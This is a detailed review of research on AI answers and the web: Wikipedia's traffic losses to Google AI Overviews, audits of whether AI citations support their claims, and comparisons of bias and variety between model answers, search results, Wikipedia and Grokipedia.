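The calculation leaves so much room for adjustment that it shows only that the studies are compatible. It is more useful for testing the larger estimates. Even if every American search had produced an AI Overview, a 38 percent loss on each would have reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by 0.40 × 0.38, or 15.2 percent. The Japanese comparison gives 16.5 percent for a period when most searches produced no summary, so something besides AI Overviews very probably contributed to that result.

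The same formula suggests that Wikipedia's losses have grown since 2024, because both the share of readers who can get an AI Overview and the share of searches that produce one have risen. Nobody has yet published a comparable estimate for 2026. The same method would be hard to use again because Google now shows the summaries in most countries, so no major language edition of Wikipedia remains unaffected for comparison.

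### Pew's click data and Google's objections

Before the experiment, the most widely quoted figures came from a Pew analysis of Americans' browsing, published in July 2025. It covered 68,879 searches by 900 adults, according to EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*. People clicked an ordinary link 8 percent of the time when an AI summary appeared, about half the rate without one.

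However, Pew compared different searches, and Google does not choose at random which ones get a summary. Fortune (2025) reports that a summary appeared for 8 percent of searches of one or two words, 53 percent of those with ten words or more, and 60 percent of those that began with a question word such as "who" or "what". Someone who types a full question may want only a fact, while someone who types a single word may be looking for a website, so full questions might have led to fewer clicks even without a summary.

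The type of question made little difference to how often people clicked in Agarwal and Sen's sample. With the summaries hidden, people averaged 0.61 clicks per search on searches that would have produced a summary and 0.66 on those that would not. Pew's comparison may therefore have come close to the true effect. However, people in the experiment opened a website in 28 percent of searches with a visible summary, compared with 8 percent in Pew's study. The two teams must have counted searches differently or studied people with different habits.

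Marketing companies have published larger estimates. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs, which sells search data, put the loss for top-ranking pages at 34.5 percent in April 2025 and 58 percent in February 2026. Seer Interactive, an agency, found a 61 percent fall in the click rate for 42 client organisations between June 2024 and September 2025. These figures have the same weakness as Pew's, and comparisons over time also include the effects of every other change Google made to its results page.

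Google rejects the conclusion that it sends websites fewer visitors. It said Pew had used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Google also said it had seen no significant drop in total web traffic. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that Google neither explained the flaws nor published any numbers. In August 2025 Google added that the volume of organic clicks had stayed about the same over the year, and that more of them were "quality clicks", meaning that people do not immediately return to the results.

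Agarwal and Sen tested the claim about quality in their June revision. If AI Overviews mainly prevented pointless visits, such visits should have been more common among people who did not see the overviews, but the two groups were similar. In both, people returned to the results page after about four in ten of the clicks that opened in the same tab, and roughly 18 percent of visits ended within ten seconds. Time spent on the websites did not differ significantly either.

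Google also objects to the Wikipedia estimate, disputing the use of search referrals as a measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Referral counts are incomplete because an app or browser does not always pass on where a visitor came from. But these gaps would create a false loss only if they had grown faster for English articles than for German and French ones.

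Google's claim about total clicks is harder to assess without its data, but it could be true even if all of these studies are right. The number of searches may be growing for reasons unrelated to AI Overviews, and shops or video sites may be gaining visitors while encyclopedias lose them.

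## Audits of whether AI answers credit and match their sources

Most people who read an AI answer never open its links, so they would not notice if one led to the wrong page. Several teams have checked the links systematically. Their results can look contradictory because they asked four different questions:

- Does the answer cite any source?
- Does it cite every page the system used?
- Do the links work?
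- Do the linked pages support what the answer says?

An answer can cite sources, leave none out and give working links, but still link to a page that doesn't support its claims. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, includes an example. In May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT, in Swedish, who the pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, and added that he was elected in March 2013 and was the first pope from Latin America. For those details it linked to Wikipedia's article about Yle, which doesn't cover the election of a pope. If ChatGPT used only the two pages it linked to and both links opened, the answer met the other three criteria.

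The details about 2013 are nevertheless true. Checking whether a linked page supports a claim does not establish whether the claim is true.

### Answers that cite nothing

A model that answers from pretraining alone has no page to cite, so how often it credits sources depends partly on how often it searches. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 people. ChatGPT searched the web for about 6 percent of its replies and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for under 3 percent. These figures include older conversations, and searching has become more common on every platform in the study.

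Companies also set very different thresholds for when their models search the web. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average factuality score but not Claude's. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, it scored 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 without. Claude scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. An AI judge gave these scores, and its ratings were within a point of human raters' only 67 to 77 percent of the time.

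*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,929 answers given in March and April 2025 by 11 search-enabled systems from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers came from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same question. About 16 percent of the answers involved no recorded search, and 30 percent had no citations. For Google's Gemini models, 92 percent of answers had no citations.

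That last figure, 92 percent, is probably a poor guide to what ordinary Gemini users saw. LMArena reaches models through an API, the connection companies provide for other people's software, and the consumer app can behave differently. In the EBU study, which tested the free Gemini app a month or two later, 42 percent of answers had no direct link to a source, which is still a lot but less than half the earlier figure.

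*Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found a similar difference between OpenAI's API and ChatGPT. Through the API, gpt-5.4-mini ran a web search for only half of 380 requests and cited 31 websites in the whole test, while ChatGPT cited 641 websites in English alone. Google's and Perplexity's API models were much closer to their consumer products.

Recent AI products cite many pages when search is on. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT averaged about 7 citations per prompt, Google 12 and Perplexity 16. Some answers still cite nothing, including answers to serious questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined AI Overviews collected for health questions in September 2026 and found that 9 percent had no sources, with 6 percent for low-risk questions and 18 percent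 for high-risk ones. Long questions partly explain these figures. Among questions of 44 words or fewer, about 6 percent of the Overviews had no sources, and the difference by risk was smaller.

### Pages that a system used but did not credit

Strauss and colleagues aimed mainly to measure the attribution gap. They counted every distinct page in a system's search log as read, and left out citations that pointed to nothing or to pages missing from the log.

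| Strauss and colleagues, March–April 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the search log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Estimated chance of any gap | 10.5% | 70.3% | 99.3% |
| Estimated average gap | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

The last two rows come from a statistical model that treats the gap in two stages, because many answers have no gap at all and the rest vary widely:

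average gap = P(gap > 0) × average gap when there is one

Gemini leaves about 3 pages uncredited per answer on average (0.703 × 4.3), and GPT-4o leaves about 0.2 (0.105 × 1.7). The estimates are for a current-affairs question on which the system logs five pages. Perplexity's systems usually logged ten, so the estimate of 3.12 for them understates their typical gap.

Strauss and colleagues doubt that OpenAI's tiny gap between pages logged and pages cited reflects excellent practice. They found that 7 percent of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from its log. Either the model produced those addresses from pretraining, or OpenAI had removed pages from the log before sharing it. If OpenAI discloses little beyond the pages it cites, the gap will be close to zero however many pages the model read. In limited tests of the consumer version of ChatGPT, the researchers also saw it visit far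 more websites than the API logs showed. This is good circumstantial evidence that the logs are incomplete, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

The gaps for the other two companies could be overestimates, because Strauss and colleagues count every logged page as relevant, on the assumption that the company has already filtered out the rest. An example from the EBU study suggests that irrelevant pages can remain. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it got a list of nine VRT pages, but the answer referred to only three of them. Some of the others were about first-class train seats, Dutch power plants and a mumps outbreak in 2012, so the answer had no reason to credit them.

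Amani and colleagues come closer to measuring uncredited use, because they compared the claims in answers with the pages that each search returned. Most of the claims they checked were grounded in search results, but some matched pages that the system had retrieved and not cited. These matches link the missing credit to particular information, although when several pages contain the same fact, a match can't prove which one the model used.

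A cited page may also have contributed almost nothing to the answer. Zhang and colleagues scored each cited page from 0 to 1 for its apparent influence on the answer. Pages scored higher if the answer cited them early, repeatedly and in many paragraphs, and if it shared their wording. ChatGPT's cited pages averaged 0.27, compared with about 0.06 for Google's and Perplexity's. This is partly because an answer with 16 sources has less room for each. Still, a long list of links can give readers a poor idea of where an answer came from.

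Strauss and colleagues argue that companies could cite more if they chose to. When two systems answered the same question, each extra page a system logged came with 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations, depending on the system. This rate varied more among one company's systems than between companies. Perplexity's reasoning models added more than twice as many citations per extra page as some of its other models. This variation would be hard to explain by a technical limit that all such systems share.

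### Links that work and claims that fail

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references, but retrieval has greatly reduced the problem. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models as "deep research" agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links opened, and at least 80 percent of citations led to a page on the right topic. Some links failed because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, so fewer links were invented than failed to open.

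Scores for factual support were much lower. An AI judge compared each claim with the cited page and found that the page supported between 39 percent (GPT-5 Mini) and 77 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) of claims. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54 percent, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2.

Support also fell when agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues tested seven caps on tool calls (mostly searches and page visits), from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's support rate was 79 percent with a cap of 2 calls, 46 percent with 10 and 17 percent with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rates at the same caps were 80, 74 and 58 percent. The paper gives the average drop as about 42 percent, but the figure is in percentage points, the average of drops of 62 and 22 points. Links worked and pages stayed on topic at every cap. Onweller and colleagues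 suggest that models with more material to combine are more likely to mix up which source a claim came from.

That is plausible, but the scoring could also explain some of the pattern. The judge gave a claim zero if the cited page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. The score therefore doesn't distinguish contradicting a source from citing the wrong one of two good pages, which is a much less serious error.

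The results also depend on how much of each page the judge saw. For the relevance check, the researchers cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. They do not give a limit for the fact check, which uses text from the same fetching step. If the same limit applied, the judge would have marked a fact halfway down a long Wikipedia article as absent. Agents that search longer may well find longer and more specialised documents, and if so, the limit would lower their scores most.

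A rule for uncited sentences could have a similar effect. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often cite this way, but a model may also add a sentence that the link was not meant to cover. The more such sentences a report contains, the lower its score.

The main comparison may also rest on fewer questions than it appears to. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but the share on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered about 30. The gap between 39 and 77 percent is too large to be due to sampling chance, but differences of a few points between models mean little.

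Other teams have also found that AI answers cite real sources that often don't fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open-weight models on biomedical research questions. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, though one model, GLM-5.1, invented some references, mostly clinical trial registration numbers. An AI judge rated 37 percent of the 4,649 citations to real papers as fully supporting the claim, 47 percent as supporting part of it, and 16 percent as pointing to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the last figure at 11 percent.

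An earlier audit by Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the cited source did not support about 30 percent of statements by GPT-4o with web search, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). Between 50 and 90 percent of whole responses were not fully supported, depending on the model. The same paper describes van Dort and Heuss's study of the inside of a retrieval system, which found that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage, so a citation is weak evidence that the model used the source.

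### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

AI Overviews reach far more people than research agents do. Oumi, an AI start-up, ran the best-known test of the overviews at the request of the New York Times. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times report, gives the main results. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent. Among the correct answers, the share not fully supported by their links rose from 37 to 56 percent.

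Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the procedure:

1. Software typed each question into Google, retrying if no Overview appeared.
2. It took a screenshot of the Overview, and a second program turned the image into text.
3. It collected the passages that the Overview's links pointed to.
4. GPT-5 compared the answer with the known correct one.
5. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether those passages supported each claim in the Overview.
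6. People checked a small sample of the judgements.

The questions came from SimpleQA, a test set built by OpenAI. One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Google linked to a Facebook post that gave no date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. Someone who checked the Wikipedia article could have found apparent support for the wrong answer.

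The figures on support come from far fewer than 4,326 searches. Oumi could judge support only where it recovered every linked passage, which left 1,609 Overviews for Gemini 3. The published comparison between the two models covers just 158 questions. In that chart, 37 and 56 percent are shares of all answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42 and 60 percent. The increase is similar either way, and with 158 questions it is too large to attribute to chance. But these questions may not be typical, because they are the ones for which Oumi could recover every linked passage for both models.

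Support also looks worse when measured by whole answers than by claims, because a single unsupported claim keeps an answer from being fully supported. Across the 1,609 Overviews, the links supported 67 percent of claims. If each claim independently had a 67 percent chance of being supported, an Overview with three claims, the average number, would be fully supported 30 percent of the time (0.67³), and one with five claims 14 percent of the time. If Gemini 3 wrote longer Overviews than Gemini 2, the extra length alone could explain some of the rise in answers without full support.

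Oumi's judge was given only the linked passages, with page titles and addresses, so it would mark a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. Webb acknowledges that Google's system may also use text outside those passages, or pages it never shows. A reader who follows the link and reads the whole page would probably find support for somewhat more claims than Oumi did.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in finding many unsupported claims. It offers a platform for building models such as HallOumi, which detects such claims, and Webb's article promotes the platform with free credits. This doesn't make the result wrong, but the hand check that Webb describes in most detail covered only 25 Overviews, all of them correct, and the version of the model that Oumi used was not public.

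Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on the corrected version that Google prefers differ by no more than about three points, which largely answers the first objection. The second objection is stronger, since The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so ordinary searches should produce fewer errors. The Times report multiplied the error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This estimate assumes that every search produces an Overview and that people's questions are as hard as SimpleQA's.

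The Decoder also notes that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. A 9 percent error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people who click the top link get a wrong answer.

### Health questions in September 2026

Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University ran the most recent large audit. On 16–18 September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set with scoring guides written by physicians. Google returned an AI Overview for 96 percent of them. About a fifth of the statements in the Overviews were factual claims with no citation.

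The researchers ran the public version of the HallOumi model on statements with a citation they could check, and it found support for 47 percent. They then checked 100 statements by hand. People judged 67 of these supported, while HallOumi classified only 54 as supported. The two disagreed on 19 statements, and in 16 of them people saw support that the model had missed.

With these counts, it is possible to correct the estimate:

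corrected share = (measured share − f) / (h − f)

Here h is the share of supported statements that HallOumi passes, 51 out of 67, or 0.761, and f is the share of unsupported statements that it passes, 3 out of 33, or 0.091. The result is (0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) = 0.567, so about 57 percent of the checkable cited statements had support. Because only 100 statements were checked by hand, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 45 to 69 percent.

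The correction raises the estimate by almost ten points, which is a reason to be careful with any audit that relies on an uncorrected AI judge. Agnoli and colleagues also mention an audit of simpler, non-medical searches in which a different judge found only 11 percent of claims unsupported. Harder questions explain some of that difference, and the choice of judge may explain much more.

Most surprisingly, Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews with well-supported statements scored no higher for accuracy and completeness than those with poorly supported ones. Overviews that cited nothing earned 40 percent of the available points, and those with citations earned 39 percent. The researchers suggest that Google's model may answer largely from pretraining, or may write the answer first and then look for matching pages, but they cannot tell which. Either would fit van Dort and Heuss's finding.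 The cited pages may also be out of date or incomplete, so an answer can match them and still lose points.

The low scores mostly reflect omissions rather than errors: leaving things out accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost. HealthBench questions are also much longer than ordinary searches and call for longer answers than an Overview usually gives. But where physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22 percent of the Overviews made one.

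### News answers checked by journalists

In the largest audit by human readers, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent.

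The sourcing category covers several of the four questions at once, so a journalist could mark an answer down because it had no link, because the link was invented, because the page did not contain the claim or because the answer credited the wrong organisation. Yle's journalists used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look researched without supporting anything. The Swiss broadcaster SRF could not find many of ChatGPT's figures on Chinese exports in either of the pages ChatGPT cited.

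Gemini accounts for much of the overall result. It had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. The other three assistants averaged about 18 percent for significant sourcing problems and 34 percent for significant issues of any kind.

The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". Gemini often wrote "according to CBC News" and then linked to a different source or to nothing. Journalists noted such unsupported attributions in 54 percent of its answers and in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's. The EBU suggests that the request may have prompted this behaviour. Few people ask for news that way, but an assistant should not credit CBC for something CBC never published, whatever the prompt.

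Human evaluators can read a whole page and notice that a source is satire, as Radio France did when Gemini quoted a comedy segment to answer a serious question about Elon Musk. But they also have an interest in the outcome. The broadcasters worry about losing readers and credit to AI companies, and they published the results together with demands on those companies. Still, anyone can check many of the specific errors in the raw findings, such as naming a dead pope as the current one.

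The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two tests. The products differed slightly because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants the first time and free ones the second. The answers in the larger study date from May and June 2025. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no second international round seems to have appeared, so the 45 percent figure describes products that are now well over a year old.

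### How well Wikipedia's footnotes hold up

Wikipedia doesn't always meet the standard by which an unsupported claim counts as a fault in an AI answer. Redi, Morgan and Fetahu (2019) noted in *Citation Needed* that Wikipedia's articles comply unevenly with its verifiability policy because checking them takes so much manual work. Some citations fall short of the rules, and some are missing.

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, checked 1,485 English Wikipedia biographies against their cited sources. They split sentences into small claims, about 100,000 of them from the main text, and had GPT-4o-mini compare each claim with the source in its footnote. The sources did not support 26.5 percent of the claims.

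They also checked the opening sections, where many readers stop. These sections often have no footnotes because they are supposed to summarise the text below. The rest of the article did not support 19 percent of the claims in them, commonly dates and places of birth or death. 82 percent of the opening claims could not be traced to a source, because the matching sentences further down had no citation either.

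The true rate of unsupported claims could be lower, because Walden and colleagues could check only sources that are free to read online, and biographies often rely on books. When a sentence cites both a website and a book, the book may contain the fact missing from the website. Editors also sometimes put one footnote at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. The true rate could also be higher, because the researchers left out sentences without footnotes, and they suspect that including every sentence that ought to have one would lower the share supported. They chose biographies because these contain many plain facts, so articles on more complicated subjects might have more unsupported claims.

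It is tempting to line these results up against the audits of AI answers, but each team used its own definition of support.

| Audit | Text checked | What counted as support | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walden and colleagues | Wikipedia biographies | At least partial support in a free online source | 73% of claims |
| Webb | AI Overviews, factual questions | Support in the linked passage | 67% of claims |
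| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health questions | Support on a cited page, corrected for the judge's errors | 57% of checkable cited statements |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 11 commercial models | Facts supported by or consistent with the page | 39–77% of citations checked |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Biomedical answers by three models | Full support in the cited paper | 37% of real citations |

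Wikipedia's figure is near the top, but it includes partly supported claims. If *OpenBioRQ* had also counted partial support, its models would have reached 84 percent. The judges, subjects and years also differ. A fair comparison would put the same questions to Wikipedia and several AI systems, and have the same people check the full text of every source. Current evidence shows that both often cite pages that do not support their claims, but without such a comparison there is no reliable way to tell how much worse AI answers are.

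## Comparisons of bias and variety in AI answers

An AI answer can match every page it cites and still be one-sided, because the pages may share a slant or leave out the same people. To see how often this happens, researchers compare AI answers with Wikipedia and ordinary search results.

### How a bias gets into an answer

Some bias is already in the writing that models are trained on. Journalists, historians and scientists have written far more about some people and places than about others, so even a model that learned perfectly from their work would give less information about the rest.

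Developers decide which texts to collect and how much weight to give each. OpenAI published these weights for GPT-3 in 2020. Wikipedia made up about 0.6 percent of the collected text but 3 percent of the text used in training, because OpenAI trained the model on Wikipedia more than three times over and on less than half of the main web collection. Any slant in Wikipedia therefore counted about five times as much as its length alone would suggest. About 93 percent of the words were English. AI companies now rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell how much weight Wikipedia has in current models.

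Later training can increase or reduce a model's bias. In 2024, David Rozado showed that a modest amount of extra training on politically slanted text could shift a model's answers to political questionnaires to the left or right. Developers can also use later training to reward balanced answers.

Retrieval can add its own bias, because a query in English sent from the United States mostly returns pages in English, many of them American, whatever country the question is about.

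### What Wikipedia leaves out

In its review of earlier research on Wikipedia's neutrality, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the site's contributors as disproportionately Western, young, white and male. It also notes that similar groups wrote many of the sources these contributors cite. About a fifth of the biographies on the English Wikipedia are about women, up from roughly 15 percent in 2015, when volunteers started Women in Red, a project to write missing biographies of women.

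Part of that gap exists because men historically held most of the posts that get people into encyclopedias, and part comes from the sources. In May 2018 a Wikipedia editor rejected a draft article on the physicist Donna Strickland because its references did not show that she was notable enough. She won a Nobel Prize that October. Even fair editors who follow the sourcing rules will tend to miss people the press has ignored.

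The geographer Mark Graham found in 2009 that Wikipedia had more articles about Antarctica than about almost any country in Africa. Coverage has grown since, but the language editions remain very unequal. English has more than 7 million articles, while Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, has fewer than 200,000. Article counts can also make an edition look better than it is. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has about 6 million articles because a bot wrote most of them, and some other small editions contain many machine translations.

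### Whether models repeat the gender gap

To show that a model increases a bias, researchers have to measure the bias in both the source and the answers on the same scale. Most studies of gender bias measure it only in the answers.

*Sports and Women's Sports* (2025) studies gender bias in language models using Olympic results, where men and women compete in parallel events and the facts are not in dispute. A model asked who won the 100 metres in 2012 can name Usain Bolt, Shelly-Ann Fraser-Pryce or both. Naming only Bolt is accurate but leaves out the women's event. When the question did not specify gender, the models consistently favoured the men's event. They did not show every kind of bias that the researchers measured, so the problem was partly that they defaulted to men's results.

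Instructions can affect bias in a model's answers more than what the model learned in training. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) examined essays a model wrote about men and women, and measured the share of sentences that portrayed the person as active and in charge. With a neutral prompt, the share was 61.0 percent for men and 59.1 percent for women. With a prompt written to be biased, the share for men rose slightly to 63.1 percent, while the share for women fell to 28.8 percent. The model showed little gender gap on this measure under the neutral prompt, but a company or user could create a large one with an instruction that readers never see.

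Neither study reports how the same men and women appear in Wikipedia or in the training text, so neither can show whether the model reproduced bias from those sources or added it.

### Counting the different claims

Variety is easier to compare across sources. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted how many different claims people would find by asking a model about a subject in many ways, and how many they would find in search results. The paper's original title was *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*. "Knowledge collapse" refers to the fear that people who rely on similar AI answers will end up with an increasingly narrow range of ideas.

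The researchers tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Three came from OpenAI, the newest being GPT-5. The rest belong to the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download. The 155 topics were 30 general ones, such as democracy and plastic waste, and 125 people and events from the United States, Argentina, Brazil, Ethiopia, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, India, China, Korea, Russia, France and Germany. For each topic, the researchers used the same 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay. They ran every model with and without retrieval, which produced 1.7 million answers.

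Another model, Llama 3.1, split the answers into 70 million claims. Software then grouped two claims together only if each implied the other. Many earlier studies had grouped sentences by similarity, which can put contradictory sentences in the same group. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity.

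A simple count of the groups would give a claim that appeared once as much importance as one that appeared ten thousand times. Wright and colleagues used the Hill–Shannon diversity instead, a measure that ecologists apply to species:

D = exp(−Σ p(i) · ln p(i))

Here p(i) is the share of all claims that belong to group i, and the exponent is the Shannon entropy. D is an effective number of claims, so a model with twice the D is effectively twice as varied. If four claims are equally common, D is 4. If one makes up 85 percent and the other three 5 percent each, D is about 1.8, because a reader will mostly see the same claim.

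Rare claims complicate the comparison. A sample of a very varied source misses more of what is there, so equal samples would understate its variety. The researchers therefore estimated how complete each sample was:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

In this formula, n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups seen once, and f₂ is the number seen twice. With 1,000 claims, 100 groups seen once and 50 seen twice, coverage is about 90 percent. The researchers then reduced the models' samples until coverage was equal for each topic.

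### More variety over time, but less than in search

D averaged about 940 when the models answered from training alone, and retrieval added about 660. The baseline, the top 40 Google results for each topic, averaged 3,110. The advantage of search over models without retrieval is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 990 to 3,350, but even the lower end is large.

The newest models in the study had closed much of the gap with search. Variety rose from one generation to the next in every family except Qwen, with the biggest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 reached 2,621, but search was still 18.7 percent ahead. Wright and colleagues call this gap a minimum because their sample of search results was less complete than their samples from the models. The rise in variety is evidence against the simplest prediction of knowledge collapse, in which each generation of models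 narrows what people read. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the study can't show whether current models have caught up with search.

Larger models did worse on average. Compared with medium-sized models, those with 27 billion parameters or more averaged about 190 lower, and those with 8 billion or fewer about 220 higher. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same well-known claims about a topic. GPT-5 is an exception to this pattern, although OpenAI doesn't disclose its size.

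The comparison with search describes what a whole population might see, since few people would read 40 pages about democracy. It doesn't conflict with Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's finding that individual chatbot and search users learned about the same number of new arguments.

Some of the measured variety may also come from errors in grouping claims. In a check by AI judges, about 14 percent of ungrouped claims belonged in an existing group. Search results draw on many human authors, who word the same fact differently. If the software misses more matches in their text than in AI answers, it will exaggerate the variety of search results.

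More variety isn't always better. In the earlier example of a model that had learned three heights for Everest, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, D is about 2.2. Training the model to give the correct height, 8,848.86 metres, every time would reduce D to 1 and improve the answers. Variety matters most on subjects such as colonialism or the Falklands War, where people disagree about what to emphasise. Even on these subjects, D can rise because a model adds false claims as well as because it adds neglected true ones.

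Retrieval helped more with general topics and with topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with topics about the other seven countries. Across the 12 countries and the general topics, the gain correlated with the variety of the search results at 0.73. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, so a model asked about Ethiopia had less material to use. Retrieval can only pass on variety that exists in the pages, and it would help less if models had written most of them.

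### The same question in another language

Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about eight countries outside the United States with the English and local-language Wikipedia articles, to see whose version of events the models gave. They left out Saudi Arabia because the Arabic articles on its topics had too little text.

In five of the eight countries, the answers contained a significantly greater variety of claims from the English article than from the local one. The reverse was not true in any country. Claims about American topics matched Wikipedia better than claims about topics from any other country.

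Longer English articles would also produce more matches, even if the models had no preference. All the prompts were in English, and somebody who asks about the Gwangju uprising in Korean might get more of what Koreans have written. The experiment does show what an English speaker is likely to miss. The matching software, InfoGap, came from a study that found large differences in the facts that the English, French and Russian Wikipedias include about LGBT people. The material for a fuller answer often exists in another language edition.

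The language of a question can change even a short factual answer from a model. In 2024 Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch asked models who owned disputed territories, using the languages of the rival claimants. A question about the Spratly Islands could get one answer in Chinese and another in Tagalog or Vietnamese. Wikipedia's editions can differ in similar ways, but a reader can open both articles and compare them, whereas a chatbot user would have to think of asking again in another language.

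Gender gaps vary with language too. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) tested older models with male and female personas. GPT-4 had more bias for the female personas in most languages other than English, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet varied less. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reflect a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly, but favour men when they generate media in the local language. A model can evidently have the right information and not use it, so a test made up only of direct questions would miss the bias.

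### The sites that AI answers cite most

AI systems that retrieve web pages often cite the same few sites. In Pew's analysis of Americans' browsing in March 2025, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most cited sites in Google's AI summaries, together making up 15 percent of the sources. They were also the most common sites in the ordinary results, at 17 percent, so the summaries were about as concentrated at the top. Wikipedia was somewhat more common in the summaries than in the ordinary results, and government sites made up 6 percent of summary sources but 2 percent of ordinary links.

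The search-data company Ahrefs counted roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia across several AI products, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). The total depends on which questions Ahrefs tracks, but so many citations make it likely that Wikipedia's gaps reach people who never open the site.

The same count, published in March 2026, included about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model. Most were in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. The total was only 1.4 percent of Wikipedia's, but Grokipedia was then five months old.

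### Grokipedia as a test case

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. It is an unusually direct test of how a model changes an encyclopedia, because the model, Grok, started from Wikipedia's articles. Fortune reported that Musk said Grok would determine what was true, partly true, false or missing in a page, then rewrite it.

For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 of Grokipedia's 885,279 launch articles and compared them with Wikipedia. That set was about 12 percent the size of English Wikipedia by number of articles, but the matching Wikipedia pages received about 69 percent of the site's human views in the month studied. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's text, but did this research independently of it.

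About 56 percent of the articles carried a notice saying that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis cut each article into overlapping passages and measured how close they were in meaning to the Wikipedia version, on a scale where 1 is the closest. The articles with a notice averaged 0.90, and those without one averaged 0.77. Two sentences on the same subject can score highly while disagreeing, as the Shannon example shows, so these scores don't measure how much text Grok copied. Grok did copy a lot of text word for word, though. An article on an Indian power station had the same opening as Wikipedia's, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996", with no credit to Wikipedia.

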